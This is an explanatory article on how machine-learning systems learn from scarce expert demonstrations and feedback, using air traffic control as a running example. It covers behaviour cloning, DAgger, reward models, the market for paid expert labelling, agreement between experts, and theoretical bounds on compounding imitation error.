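# Learning from scarce expert demonstrations and feedback in operational domains

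## How machines learn from experts, and what makes expert data sparse

Learning from experts is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system acquires a skill from people who already have it. The system may copy experts' actions or adjust its own behaviour in response to their feedback. Developers use these methods where nobody can write a formula that scores performance, which is true of most skilled work. Thousands of people can teach a system to answer everyday questions politely, but few can teach it flying, air traffic control, emergency triage or surgery. These experts' time is expensive, and the situations in which their skill matters most are rare.

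A policy is the learned rule that maps a situation to an action or an answer. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions an expert took in them, and a comparison is an expert's statement that one of two outputs or action sequences is better. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the expert as one or more proficient agents, human or otherwise, and adds that a learner trained to imitate is not in general meant to outperform its expert. In experiments, many researchers replace scarce human experts with a planning program or a larger AI model, which can label as many cases as the researchers want. Such experiments show what a method does with expert labels, but much less about what it takes to get those labels from people.

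### Three ways of learning

Behaviour cloning means training a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, using demonstrations alone. Developers adjust the policy until its predictions match the expert's actions as often as possible. This requires neither a simulator nor an expert's presence during training. However, the record includes only situations the expert got into. Once the policy is in use, its own actions determine what comes next, so a small error leads to a situation slightly unlike any in the record, where another error is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how such errors compound over a long task.

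They also showed the effect in a racing game. A human expert steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple controller learned to predict the joystick position from the screen image, five times a second. More expert laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake.

Interactive imitation supplies those examples. Here the expert also labels or corrects situations that the learner itself reaches. The standard version is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It runs as a loop:

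1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the record by behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task under its current policy, while the system records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert goes through those situations and gives the action that he or she would have taken in each.
4. The developers add the new labels to all the earlier data, retrain the policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

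After the last round they keep whichever policy did best on validation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a 2025 textbook, describes the expert in step 3 as asking whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. On the racing track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and it never did after fifteen.

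The loop takes expert time, and some of that time goes to labels that are largely wasted, because early policies get into situations that a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues therefore allow a variant in which the expert makes a share of the decisions in the early rounds. They tested it in a second game, *Super Mario Bros.* When they halved the expert's share each round, the character travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage, compared with 2,980 when the learner had sole control after the first round (a full stage is about 4,200 to 4,300). The gain is small, and the expert was a planning program, so labeling took no human time. With a human expert, avoiding wasted labels could matter more, though the experiment did not measure this. The loop also requires letting a half-trained policy make mistakes, so work with passengers or patients needs a simulator.

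In the remaining approach, the expert judges the policy's behaviour. Developers train or prompt a model, called a reward model, to predict the expert's judgement, then use its scores to train the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the pattern that most later work follows, in which three processes run side by side. The policy acts, and training adjusts it to raise the score that the reward model predicts. Software cuts pairs of one-to-two-second clips from this behaviour, and a person says which clip is better, that the two are equal, or that they cannot be compared. Training also updates the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

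The link between scores and answers is a short formula. The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total for the clip, R(A) for clip A and R(B) for clip B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If clips A and B have equal totals, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If A's total is one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until these predictions fit people's actual choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

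Developers use a reward model because training a policy directly on an expert's scores requires too many of them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained language models to write short stories and research plans. Direct training on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs, which was feasible only because the "expert" was itself a stronger language model. With a reward model, a small set of judgements can support much more practice. People in the 2017 experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions. Developers can also test the reward model separately before they train anything against it, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The risk is over-optimisation, the point in training at which the reward model's score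 still rises while the expert's own judgement of the output falls.

Experts can also give their judgements as prose. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the expert wrote down the merits and faults of each piece before scoring it. To teach the reward model from the full text, the researchers either put guidance drawn from it into the model's instructions or trained the model to reproduce it.

People can often recognise good work that they could not produce, which gives judging a general advantage over demonstrating. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. But the advantage depends on who is able to judge. The raters in the 2017 study were contractors who were given a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per comparison. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Nobody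 could recognise a sound plan for a busy piece of airspace with so little instruction and so little time per comparison.

### What makes a domain operational

An operational domain is a field of live work in which decisions follow one another under time pressure and errors have real consequences. Each episode of a task involves a long series of decisions, and the number of decisions is the task's horizon. Each decision changes the situation for the next. The situation also keeps changing while a system computes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that a sensible target for a robot can be out of date before the robot acts on it.

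Critical events are rare in operational domains. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2022 analysis of driving safety, attributes the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe to the combination of rare dangerous events and a driving environment that can vary in very many ways. It finds the same combination in aerospace and in medical diagnosis, where rare diseases are hard to detect reliably. Errors are harmful during training as well as afterwards. Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt may break something or leave the machine unable to continue its original plan. Learning by trial and error on the live task is therefore seldom acceptable.

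Records exist, but they are often not public. NATS, the company that runs en route air traffic control in the United Kingdom, teaches new controllers in a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) rebuilt those exercises for software but cannot publish them because they are proprietary. They plan to release an open set of equivalent scenarios.

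Operational work differs from mathematics and programming mainly because no program can reliably tell a good decision from a bad one. When software can verify an answer, developers can produce training data without asking anyone. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of pairing a correct solution to a mathematical problem with an incorrect one. In air traffic control, a computer can easily check whether aircraft stay at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the basic course requires, but that check alone can't reliably show whether a controller's decision was good.

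The trial by Carvell and colleagues shows why the measurement falls short. In January 2025 they put two control programs through the course's examination exercises, and neither program let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance. The assessor still graded both unsatisfactory on safety. Controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and the programs had repeatedly given instructions without that assurance. For one of them the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Neither program had learned from demonstrations (one followed hand-written rules, the other searched for efficient routes), but the same examiners would judge a learned policy. Better automatic measures may come closer to the assessor's judgement. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of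 UK En Route Airspace*, describe a software replica of the airspace over London whose automatic measures include indicators of assured safety. They still believe that such numbers do not fully capture the quality of a controller's decisions, and they keep qualified controllers in the assessment.

### Four kinds of sparsity

When people say expert data are scarce, they may mean few records, few experts, poor coverage of rare situations, or little information in each judgement. The distinction matters because spending money on one shortage can leave the others unchanged.

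Expert data is sparse in the simplest sense when there are too few records. If the record contains three examples of some conflict between aircraft, and the controller turned the same aircraft left each time, a model trained on them cannot learn whether turning left was necessary or merely convenient. A small record makes the policy less accurate in ordinary situations. It also makes the policy harder to test, because developers must hold back part of the record for testing and have little to spare. Restricted access has the same effect on anyone outside the organisation. The replica built by Pepper and colleagues draws on more than 20 million flights since 2016, with aircraft positions about every six seconds and the controllers' timed instructions, but a developer without access to NATS's systems starts with none of this data.

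Having few experts is a different problem from having few records, because two people can generate thousands of records between them. A policy cloned from one controller acquires that controller's habits along with the skill, and the data doesn't distinguish the two. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, a 2025 study of robot training data, treats who demonstrates as its own dimension, apart from the task and the robot. How much it matters that the group of experts is small depends on how far experts in the field agree. Having few experts also slows the work, since each round of interactive imitation and each test has to wait for someone qualified. In the NATS procedure, each verdict on a version of a program requires at least two qualified people, because an instructor watches three half-hour runs and writes a report on each, and a separate certified assessor then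 weighs the reports together.

Coverage is how far the expert data include the situations the policy will meet in use, and a large dataset can have very little of it. In the *Super Mario Bros.* experiment by Ross and colleagues, the expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned controller therefore had no example of standing right against an obstacle. When that happened it stayed stuck, and more expert data did not help. When coverage is broad, fewer demonstrations can be enough. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that when researchers varied both the surroundings and the objects, policies trained on a quarter of the demonstrations generalised about as well as those trained on all of them. The 2025 study likewise found that variety of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations per task.

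Those researchers could vary the conditions as they wanted, by moving the robot to another room or handing it another object. Nobody can stage a radio failure in live traffic, and a simulator contains only the emergencies that somebody has built into it; Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and airspace incursions to future work. Poor coverage harms behaviour in these unusual situations, and an average score over typical cases will not show the harm.

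Each expert judgement also contains little information. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's example of a car at a crossroads, a demonstration records that the expert turned right, but not whether turning left would have been nearly as good or disastrous. A comparison contains even less, because it records only which of two options the expert preferred. If the options are long clips, it doesn't show which decision made the difference. The preferred option may also be poor, since the expert judged only that the other was worse. Some information is discarded after collection. Lambert notes that developers have asked raters to grade their preference on an eight-point scale and then reduced the grade to "better" or "worse" for training.

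This shortage harms the reward model most. When judgements are few and thin, many scoring rules fit the data equally well, and some of them reward the wrong thing. Ye and Benton found that reward models trained only on the expert's numerical scores were much less robust than those trained on the full written assessment. However, a language model wrote those assessments, and human experts may write less, or less consistently. The NATS reports suggest that written reasons help because they identify specific errors. A developer could learn only that something was wrong from a grade of "unsatisfactory" for coordination with neighbouring sectors. The written comment beside it described three cases in which aircraft had missed their agreed exit levels, including one that missed by enough to involve two other sectors.

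### An invented example

Later sections use the following invented case to make quantities concrete. An air traffic service wants an assistant that follows the radar picture for one sector and suggests the controller's next instruction, such as a new heading, level or speed. The service has 50 recorded sessions of 200 decisions each. Two experienced controllers can give 40 hours in total to help. The sessions come from ordinary traffic, so they contain few close calls and perhaps no emergencies. A simulator is available for practice.

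Behaviour cloning could start immediately from the 50 sessions and use none of the 40 hours. For interactive imitation, the two controllers would spend their time reviewing situations the assistant had reached in the simulator and giving the instruction they would have issued. To build a reward model, they would compare pairs of the assistant's plans or write assessments of them. The service has no third controller to ask if the two disagree about a plan. The 40 hours must also cover testing the finished assistant.

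## Surveys and agreement studies: how many experts there are and how far they agree

An air traffic service with two controllers and 40 hours of their time might ask whether it could hire more. There is now a market for this kind of help, in which brokers recruit professionals and AI developers pay them by the hour to write test cases, grade a model's answers and set the grading criteria. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (CNN, February 2026), Gold reported that an analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, valued the business at $17 billion or more.

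### Supply and pay in 2026

Much of the public information comes from one broker, Mercor, and often from its chief executive, Brendan Foody. Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. But only about 30,000 professionals work in a given week, according to Mercor's own figure, cited in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on the people who do this work.

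Most of them probably work part-time. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI, Mercor pays over $4 million a day at an average of $111 an hour. If these figures and the 30,000 cover the same period, the work comes to roughly 250,000 hours a week, or about eight hours per person on average. Fortune (2026) reports that some contractors work ten hours a week and others 40 or more.

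Pay depends heavily on the profession. The rates below come from Dagens PS, Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, and PYMNTS, which repeats figures from Bloomberg.

| Expert | Advertised pay per hour (US dollars) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to 400 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry specialist | up to 350 | CBS News |
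| Dermatologist | up to 250 | Mint |
| Physicians in general | 110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Finance specialist | 60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicist | 170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers in general | 60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Poet | up to 150 | Mint |
| Software engineer | up to 120 | PYMNTS |
| Generalist reviewer | 50 | CBS News |

Many of these figures are upper limits from job advertisements, so typical earnings may be lower. The average across the industry, including simple tasks, is about $31 an hour, according to Mercor's own compilation of data from salary websites. CBS News lists air traffic controllers among the experts that AI companies want, but gives no rate for them.

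The best-known claim about scarcity is Foody's statement that AI laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. Dagens PS reports the figure second-hand, probably from the interview with the American magazine *Fast Company* that supplied most of his other statements in the article. The article gives no method for the estimate and no breakdown by profession. Its opening also broadens the claim from Mercor's supply to supply in general.

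Foody has an interest in the answer because his company, Mercor, sells expert time. In November 2026 he announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion. Even an accurate count of Mercor's unfilled orders would be a poor measure of the total shortage, because a laboratory may place the same order with two brokers. The count also reflects demand from a particular group of buyers. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report from financial documents that the company depends heavily on the developers of large AI models. The shortage may be milder or more severe for hospitals and air traffic services.

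### Can money buy enough experts?

There is a good case that money can buy more expert time. Dagens PS quotes a doctor whose hourly pay from Mercor matches his pay as a physician. In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, a school social worker in Florida earns as much from 20 hours a week of training AI as from 40 hours of helping families. Candidates also appear to be plentiful, since Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*. The sums are small beside the other costs of an operational system, such as software that advises on live traffic. At $400 an hour, the highest rate in the table, the 40 hours in the invented example would cost $16,000. Another 400 hours, if the service could buy them at that rate, would cost $160,000.

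The objection is that the people who could sell those hours are already on duty. El Cronista also describes a hospital doctor in San Francisco who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and adds about ten hours for Mercor on her days off. Higher pay might persuade her to add a few more, but she would soon be too tired to do either job well. Controllers face the same limit, and an employer that releases them to label data must find others to cover their shifts.

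Two further limits are unrelated to pay. When records are secret or proprietary, only people with permission to see them can label them, so a broker's network is of little use. Some professions are also very small. If only a dozen controllers know a particular piece of airspace well, a higher rate will not produce another this year, because training one takes many months. Retired staff could ease all of these limits, and these points rest more on reasoning than on measurement. But they suggest that general professional knowledge, such as medicine or law, is much easier to buy than current experience of one unit's live work.

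Developers have in any case spent their money elsewhere. Foody told CNN that Mercor hires mostly software engineers, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 208 occupations, out of 923, for which public tests of AI systems include at least five questions on some task. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Because the map counts tests, it shows where developers have directed their effort, not where experts are hardest to find.

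None of these figures measures the quality of the data. A contractor told bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. Headcount and output could both have risen on that project while contractors took less care over each judgement. Mercor told Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI to write their critiques of AI, so a developer who pays for a physician's opinion could receive a language model's instead.

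### Measuring agreement

A more direct way to assess expert judgements is to give the same cases to several experts and see how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who both approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither is paying attention. Researchers therefore use scores that subtract the agreement expected by chance. The most common for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

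kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose the two controllers in the invented example each mark the same 100 instructions from the assistant as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 84, both reject 4, and each rejects 6 that the other accepts, so they agree on 88 of the 100. But each controller accepted 90% of the instructions. Two people accepting at random at that rate would be expected to agree 82% of the time, both accepting 81% and both rejecting 1%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. The low score reflects how little they agreed about which instructions to reject. At least one controller rejected 16 instructions, but both rejected only 4 of those. If each had accepted half the instructions, chance agreement would have been 50%,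 and the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

At 90 seconds per instruction, this exercise would take five of the 40 hours of expert time. The approximate 95% interval for kappa would still be wide, from about 0 to 0.7.

### How far physicians agree

The largest recent studies are in medicine. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether five language models had answered clinical questions correctly, using a core set of 200 items. Averaged over all 45 pairs of physicians and the five models, raw agreement was 84.1% and kappa was 0.612. The gap between the two measures was widest for the two models that were seldom right, as expected from the arithmetic above. The physicians agreed far less about how difficult the questions were. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar chance-corrected score that can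 handle more than two raters, was 0.598 for correctness and 0.208 for difficulty. Developers can therefore expect experts to be less consistent about which cases are hard than about which answers are wrong.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a much larger collection in which physicians decide whether a model's reply in a health conversation meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. If every case had two graders, kappa would be about 0.36.

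In these data, the conversations closest to an operational decision are about emergency referral, where the question is whether someone needs urgent care. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of these cases, slightly more than average. They were reading text, with no patient present and no time pressure, so the figure is only weak evidence of how far emergency staff, pilots or controllers would agree at work.

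Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the disagreement and found that little of it came from some physicians being stricter than others. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying graders changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The wording of the criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from differences between individual cases, which include real differences in quality between replies as well as differences of opinion about them.

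In this study, physicians agreed about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad, and split over borderline ones. Part of that pattern is automatic, because the study measured quality from the same votes it used to measure agreement, but a weaker pattern remained after a check designed to reduce the overlap. A developer who saves expert time by sending only doubtful cases should therefore expect more disagreement than the study's averages. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving experts more information about each case may make their judgements more consistent, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

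The choice of panel also affects the result. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 matched decisions about Chinese medical answers and found substantial but uneven agreement. The same automated grader scored 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the difference came from the physicians' judgements. The difficult answers were often broadly plausible but left out a drug restriction or the threshold for seeking emergency care, omissions that would matter a great deal in practice.

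High agreement would not prove that experts are right, because people who learned from the same teachers can share the same mistake. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws on a 2009 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Controllers have both in routine traffic. They get very little practice with rare emergencies, so they could agree on how to handle one without ever having tested their opinion in practice. For some triage decisions, professionals have no agreed right answer.

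### Personal habit and professional standard

Disagreement between experts is visible only when a study includes several of them. Suppose 30% of qualified controllers prefer to resolve a certain conflict by turning the faster aircraft, and the profession regards this as a matter of taste. The chance that two randomly chosen controllers both have this preference is 9%, and if they do, it will look like a rule however many sessions they record. With five controllers, the chance that all share the preference falls to about 0.2%. These figures assume that the controllers acquired their preferences independently, which is probably untrue of colleagues who trained in the same unit.

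Differences between the two controllers also make learning harder. To avoid a conflict, one might turn an aircraft left and the other might turn it right, and both choices could be acceptable. A simple policy that predicts the average heading would send the aircraft straight on, which neither controller would have done. The learner also can't tell whether both methods are good or one is a bad habit.

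Disagreement between experts was a problem for developers long before current AI systems. *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation* (2011) describes STOP, a program that produced written material for smokers. Its developers held 30 sessions in which experts worked through 24 smokers' questionnaires while thinking aloud. The experts wrote so differently that the developers struggled to extract rules, and they later wondered whether they should have used a single expert. That would have made the rules easier to find, but it would also have hidden the disagreement between experts.

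The low figure for physician identity in HealthBench reduces this worry for one kind of habit, a general tendency to be lenient or strict. However, those physicians answered yes or no to a fixed criterion, which leaves far less room for personal style than a controller has when choosing a heading, level or speed.

### Teachers who know different things

Experts also differ in what they know best. Reward models usually treat all judgements as equally reliable, whoever gave them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied what this assumption costs. They started from the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B, and multiplied both totals by a number, beta, that represents the teacher's expertise on that particular comparison:

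exp(beta × R(A)) / (exp(beta × R(A)) + exp(beta × R(B))).

With a beta of 1, this is the standard formula. With a beta of 0.1, a teacher chooses a clip that is better by one point only about 52% of the time. The expertise problem is to decide which teacher to ask about which comparison when their betas are unknown.

The researchers built four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task, and trained a learner on two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a jointed figure walk. Always asking the teacher most reliable on the comparison at hand, rather than a random one, raised the average final score over five runs from 396 to 756 on the pole and from 259 to 890 on the walker. The gain on the walker is clear, but scores on the pole varied so much between runs that the size of the gain there is uncertain.

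No teacher could judge some comparisons, typically because the two clips came from different regions. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these comparisons by pairing similar clips. This method alone lowered the score on the pole task to 580, possibly because the learner gains little from comparing near-identical clips. When they also favoured pairs for which several copies of the reward model gave different predictions, the score was 794. On the walker task, all these methods performed about equally well.

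The study shows how much a developer could gain from knowing which teachers are expert in what, but it doesn't provide a way to find this out. Its program could look up each teacher's beta, which the researchers acknowledge is impossible with real people. They suggested estimating expertise from how consistently a teacher answers similar questions, but left that to future work. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) addresses a related problem outside reward modelling. Its method divides situations into groups and learns whose advice to follow in each group. This requires feedback on how past decisions turned out, but in operational work a bad decision often has no visible consequence.

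The service in the invented example has only two controllers, so it might not need an algorithm to choose which one to ask. The developers could check duty records to see who has worked more night traffic or more military crossings, and direct their questions accordingly. But then only one expert would answer each kind of question, and the assistant would be more likely to learn that person's habits as though they were the standard.

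## Theory: how many demonstrations and comparisons a learner needs

Even if the two controllers in the invented example agreed about everything, the service would still have only 50 recorded sessions and 40 hours of their time. Learning theorists try to prove how well a learner can do with a fixed amount of expert data. An upper bound guarantees that a particular method will fall short of the expert by no more than a certain amount. A lower bound shows that every method will fall short by at least a certain amount on some task. Most bounds leave out constant factors, so they are more useful for seeing how data needs grow with task length than for predicting how many recordings one project needs.

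### Why small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy differs from the expert in a share e of the situations the expert meets. If an error did no harm beyond the decision itself, a session of H decisions would contain eH bad decisions on average. But an error can also take the policy somewhere that no recording covers, and Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total cost can then grow with the square of the horizon. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument:

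1. The policy makes its first error at decision t with probability e(1 − e)^(t − 1), because it must get the previous t − 1 decisions right.
2. In the worst case it never recovers. It then loses that decision and all later ones, which is H − t + 1 decisions.
3. Adding this up over the session gives an expected loss of eH + e(1 − e)(H − 1) + … + e(1 − e)^(H − 1).
4. Each of the H terms is at most eH, so the total is at most eH². No policy can lose more than the whole session, so the loss is at most min(H, eH²).

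Suppose the air traffic assistant differs from the controllers in 0.5% of decisions, and a session has 200 decisions. If each error affected only one decision, the assistant would make one bad decision per session on average. The chance of an error-free session is 0.995^200, or about 37%. If the assistant never recovers from an error, the sum in step 3 is about 74 lost decisions. The simpler bound, eH², is 0.005 × 40,000 = 200, which is every decision in the session, so it gives no guarantee.

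That bound falls to 10 lost decisions only if the assistant differs from the controllers at most once in 4,000 decisions. The service's record contains only 10,000 decisions, so the developers would struggle even to measure such a low rate.

### Situations missing from the record

The argument so far takes the error rate as given, but the error rate depends on the amount of data. One source of error is a situation that never occurs in the recordings. If a situation arises in one session in 100, the chance that 50 independent recordings all miss it is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The service would need about 300 sessions for a 95% chance of recording it at least once. If there are ten such situations, the service should expect 50 recordings to miss about six of them. Sessions from the same week share weather and traffic patterns, so they are not fully independent, and the real gaps are probably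 larger.

Rajaraman and colleagues derived a general rate from this kind of gap. They studied a learner that treats every situation as a separate entry in a table and learns nothing about one entry from another. Let |S| be the number of possible situations and N the number of recorded sessions. Very rare situations do little harm because they seldom come up, and common ones do little harm because the record almost certainly includes them. A situation with frequency p is both missing from the record and present at a given decision with probability p(1 − p)^N, which is never more than about 0.37/N. Summing over all situations, the chance of facing an unrecorded one is at most of the order of |S|/N. Putting this in place of e gives

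expected loss ≈ |S|H²/N.

Behaviour cloning achieves this rate if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. For an expert whose choices vary, Rajaraman and colleagues proved the same rate with an extra factor that grows only with the logarithm of N.

In the invented example, with 1,000 possible situations and 50 recorded sessions, the formula gives 800,000 lost decisions per session, although a session has only 200 decisions. Reducing the loss to 10 would take about four million sessions, because this learner cannot generalise. If the record shows how a controller separated two aircraft at one level, the learner cannot use it to handle the same two aircraft a level higher.

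They also proved a lower bound of the same size, which holds even if the learner can act for N sessions and ask the expert about every situation it reaches. So in the worst case DAgger, the interactive method described earlier, cannot improve on behaviour cloning. The proof uses tasks in which a wrong guess ruins the rest of the session, and in situations the learner has never visited, it doesn't know what the expert would do or where any action leads. Ross and Bagnell's original example did not establish this bound, because behaviour cloning learns that example perfectly from a single demonstration.

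A learner that knows how actions change the situation can do better. For such a learner, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, reduce the growth from H² to H^1.5 and prove that no method can improve on that growth in general. For 200 decisions, the saving is a factor of about 14. Their method copies the expert wherever the record contains an action. Elsewhere, it plans actions so that it encounters each situation about as often as the expert does. The proof requires exact knowledge of how the world responds, which a traffic simulator only approximates.

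### When the horizon stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs does not depend on the horizon. The central idea is to count whole sessions instead of single decisions. For more than a decade, researchers had generally considered compounding error a built-in weakness of behaviour cloning.

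Imagine a list of M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. Training picks a candidate that reproduces every action in n recorded sessions. Now take a wrong candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a share q of sessions. It fits all n recordings with probability (1 − q)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of bad luck, every candidate that fits the record has a q of at most about

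ln(M/δ) / n.

The next step removes the compounding. Until the first departure, a session under the policy looks the same as one under the expert, so the share of sessions with a departure, q, is the same whichever is in control. If the loss in a session is at most R, the expected loss is at most R times q, a bound that does not include the number of decisions in a session.

With 1,000 candidates, 50 sessions and a 5% chance of bad luck, the formula gives ln(20,000)/50, or about 0.20. The assistant would depart from the controllers in at most about a fifth of sessions, whether a session had 200 decisions or 2,000. Foster and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the training objective that most developers use, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. With this objective, a slightly imperfect fit does only limited harm. If developers instead count wrong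 actions, the harm can grow in proportion to the number of decisions in a session.

This is compatible with the lower bound of |S|H²/N because the two results make different assumptions about the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues allowed the expert to follow an unrelated rule at every decision, so the learner must learn H separate rules and ln(M) grows in proportion to H. They also let every decision add to the loss, so R grows with H as well, and the product of the two grows as H². Foster and colleagues allow for a single rule that applies throughout the session, as when the same neural network makes every decision. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss grows with the horizon as follows:

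| | One rule for the whole session | A separate rule for every decision |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of a session has a fixed cap | no growth | H |
| Every decision can add to the cost | H | H² |

A controller presumably uses much the same rules throughout a shift, so the middle column fits the assistant better. The right row depends on whether the service counts delay, which adds up over a session, or losses of separation, where a single one may be enough to fail the session.

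The assumption that the list includes the expert's own policy is harder to meet. A longer list is more likely to include it but requires more data. If specifying a policy took 1,000 yes-or-no choices, ln(M) would be about 693, and the same one-in-five guarantee would require roughly 3,500 sessions instead of 50.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning trained neural networks, with horizons from 50 to 500 decisions. On a simulated walking figure, the horizon made little difference to the clone's performance relative to its expert. On an Atari game, longer sessions gave slightly better results, which they suggest is because longer sessions contain more examples. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, performance fell as the sequences grew longer, probably because longer sequences need a more complicated rule. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, which ensured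 that it could represent the expert's policy, but no one can ensure this when the expert is a human controller.

The results are also less favourable when the expert's choices vary, as they could in a record from two controllers with different habits. In the worst case, the error then falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many sessions instead of twice as many. If every decision can add to the total loss, the number of sessions needed again grows with H².

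### Continuous actions

The argument about whole sessions depends on exact agreement between the policy and the expert. That makes sense for an assistant that chooses headings from a fixed list, but it fails when the action is a continuous quantity, such as the force on a control stick or the angle of a surgical instrument. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that a learner can estimate a smooth curve from n points with an average error of about 1/n and still never hit the exact value. By the earlier measure, such a policy departs from the expert in every session. Rounding the actions to a fixed list does not solve this, because the rounding errors can compound too.

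The outcome depends instead on whether small errors stay small. For example, suppose a machine has a single variable x, its deviation from course. At each step the machine multiplies x by either 1.05 or −1.05, depending on which kind of machine it is, and then adds the operator's correction. The expert knows which kind it is, but the learner can't tell from the demonstrations because they all stay exactly on course. The learner must choose a correction of the form kx. If it chooses k = −1.05, the deviation disappears on one machine and more than doubles in size at every step on the other. If it does nothing, the deviation grows by 5% a step on both. No value of k keeps the growth below 5% on both machines, and after 200 steps 5% growth multiplies an error by about 17,000.

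This machine is unstable to begin with, but Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger result for machines that settle down if left alone. They constructed pairs of machines, each with an expert who keeps it steady, such that the corrections suited to one machine destabilise the other. The demonstrations look the same in both cases. The learner could avoid destabilising the machine by doing nothing, but then it would no longer be imitating the expert. In such tasks the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's own situations by a factor proportional to 1.05^H, up to a cap. This holds for any training method that uses demonstrations alone and produces a simple policy, meaning one that is smooth, has no memory, and varies at random, if at all, by the same amount in every situation.

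For machines that are unstable when left alone, the factor can grow as 2^H. This result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it uses, although the proof requires a machine with enough separate variables.

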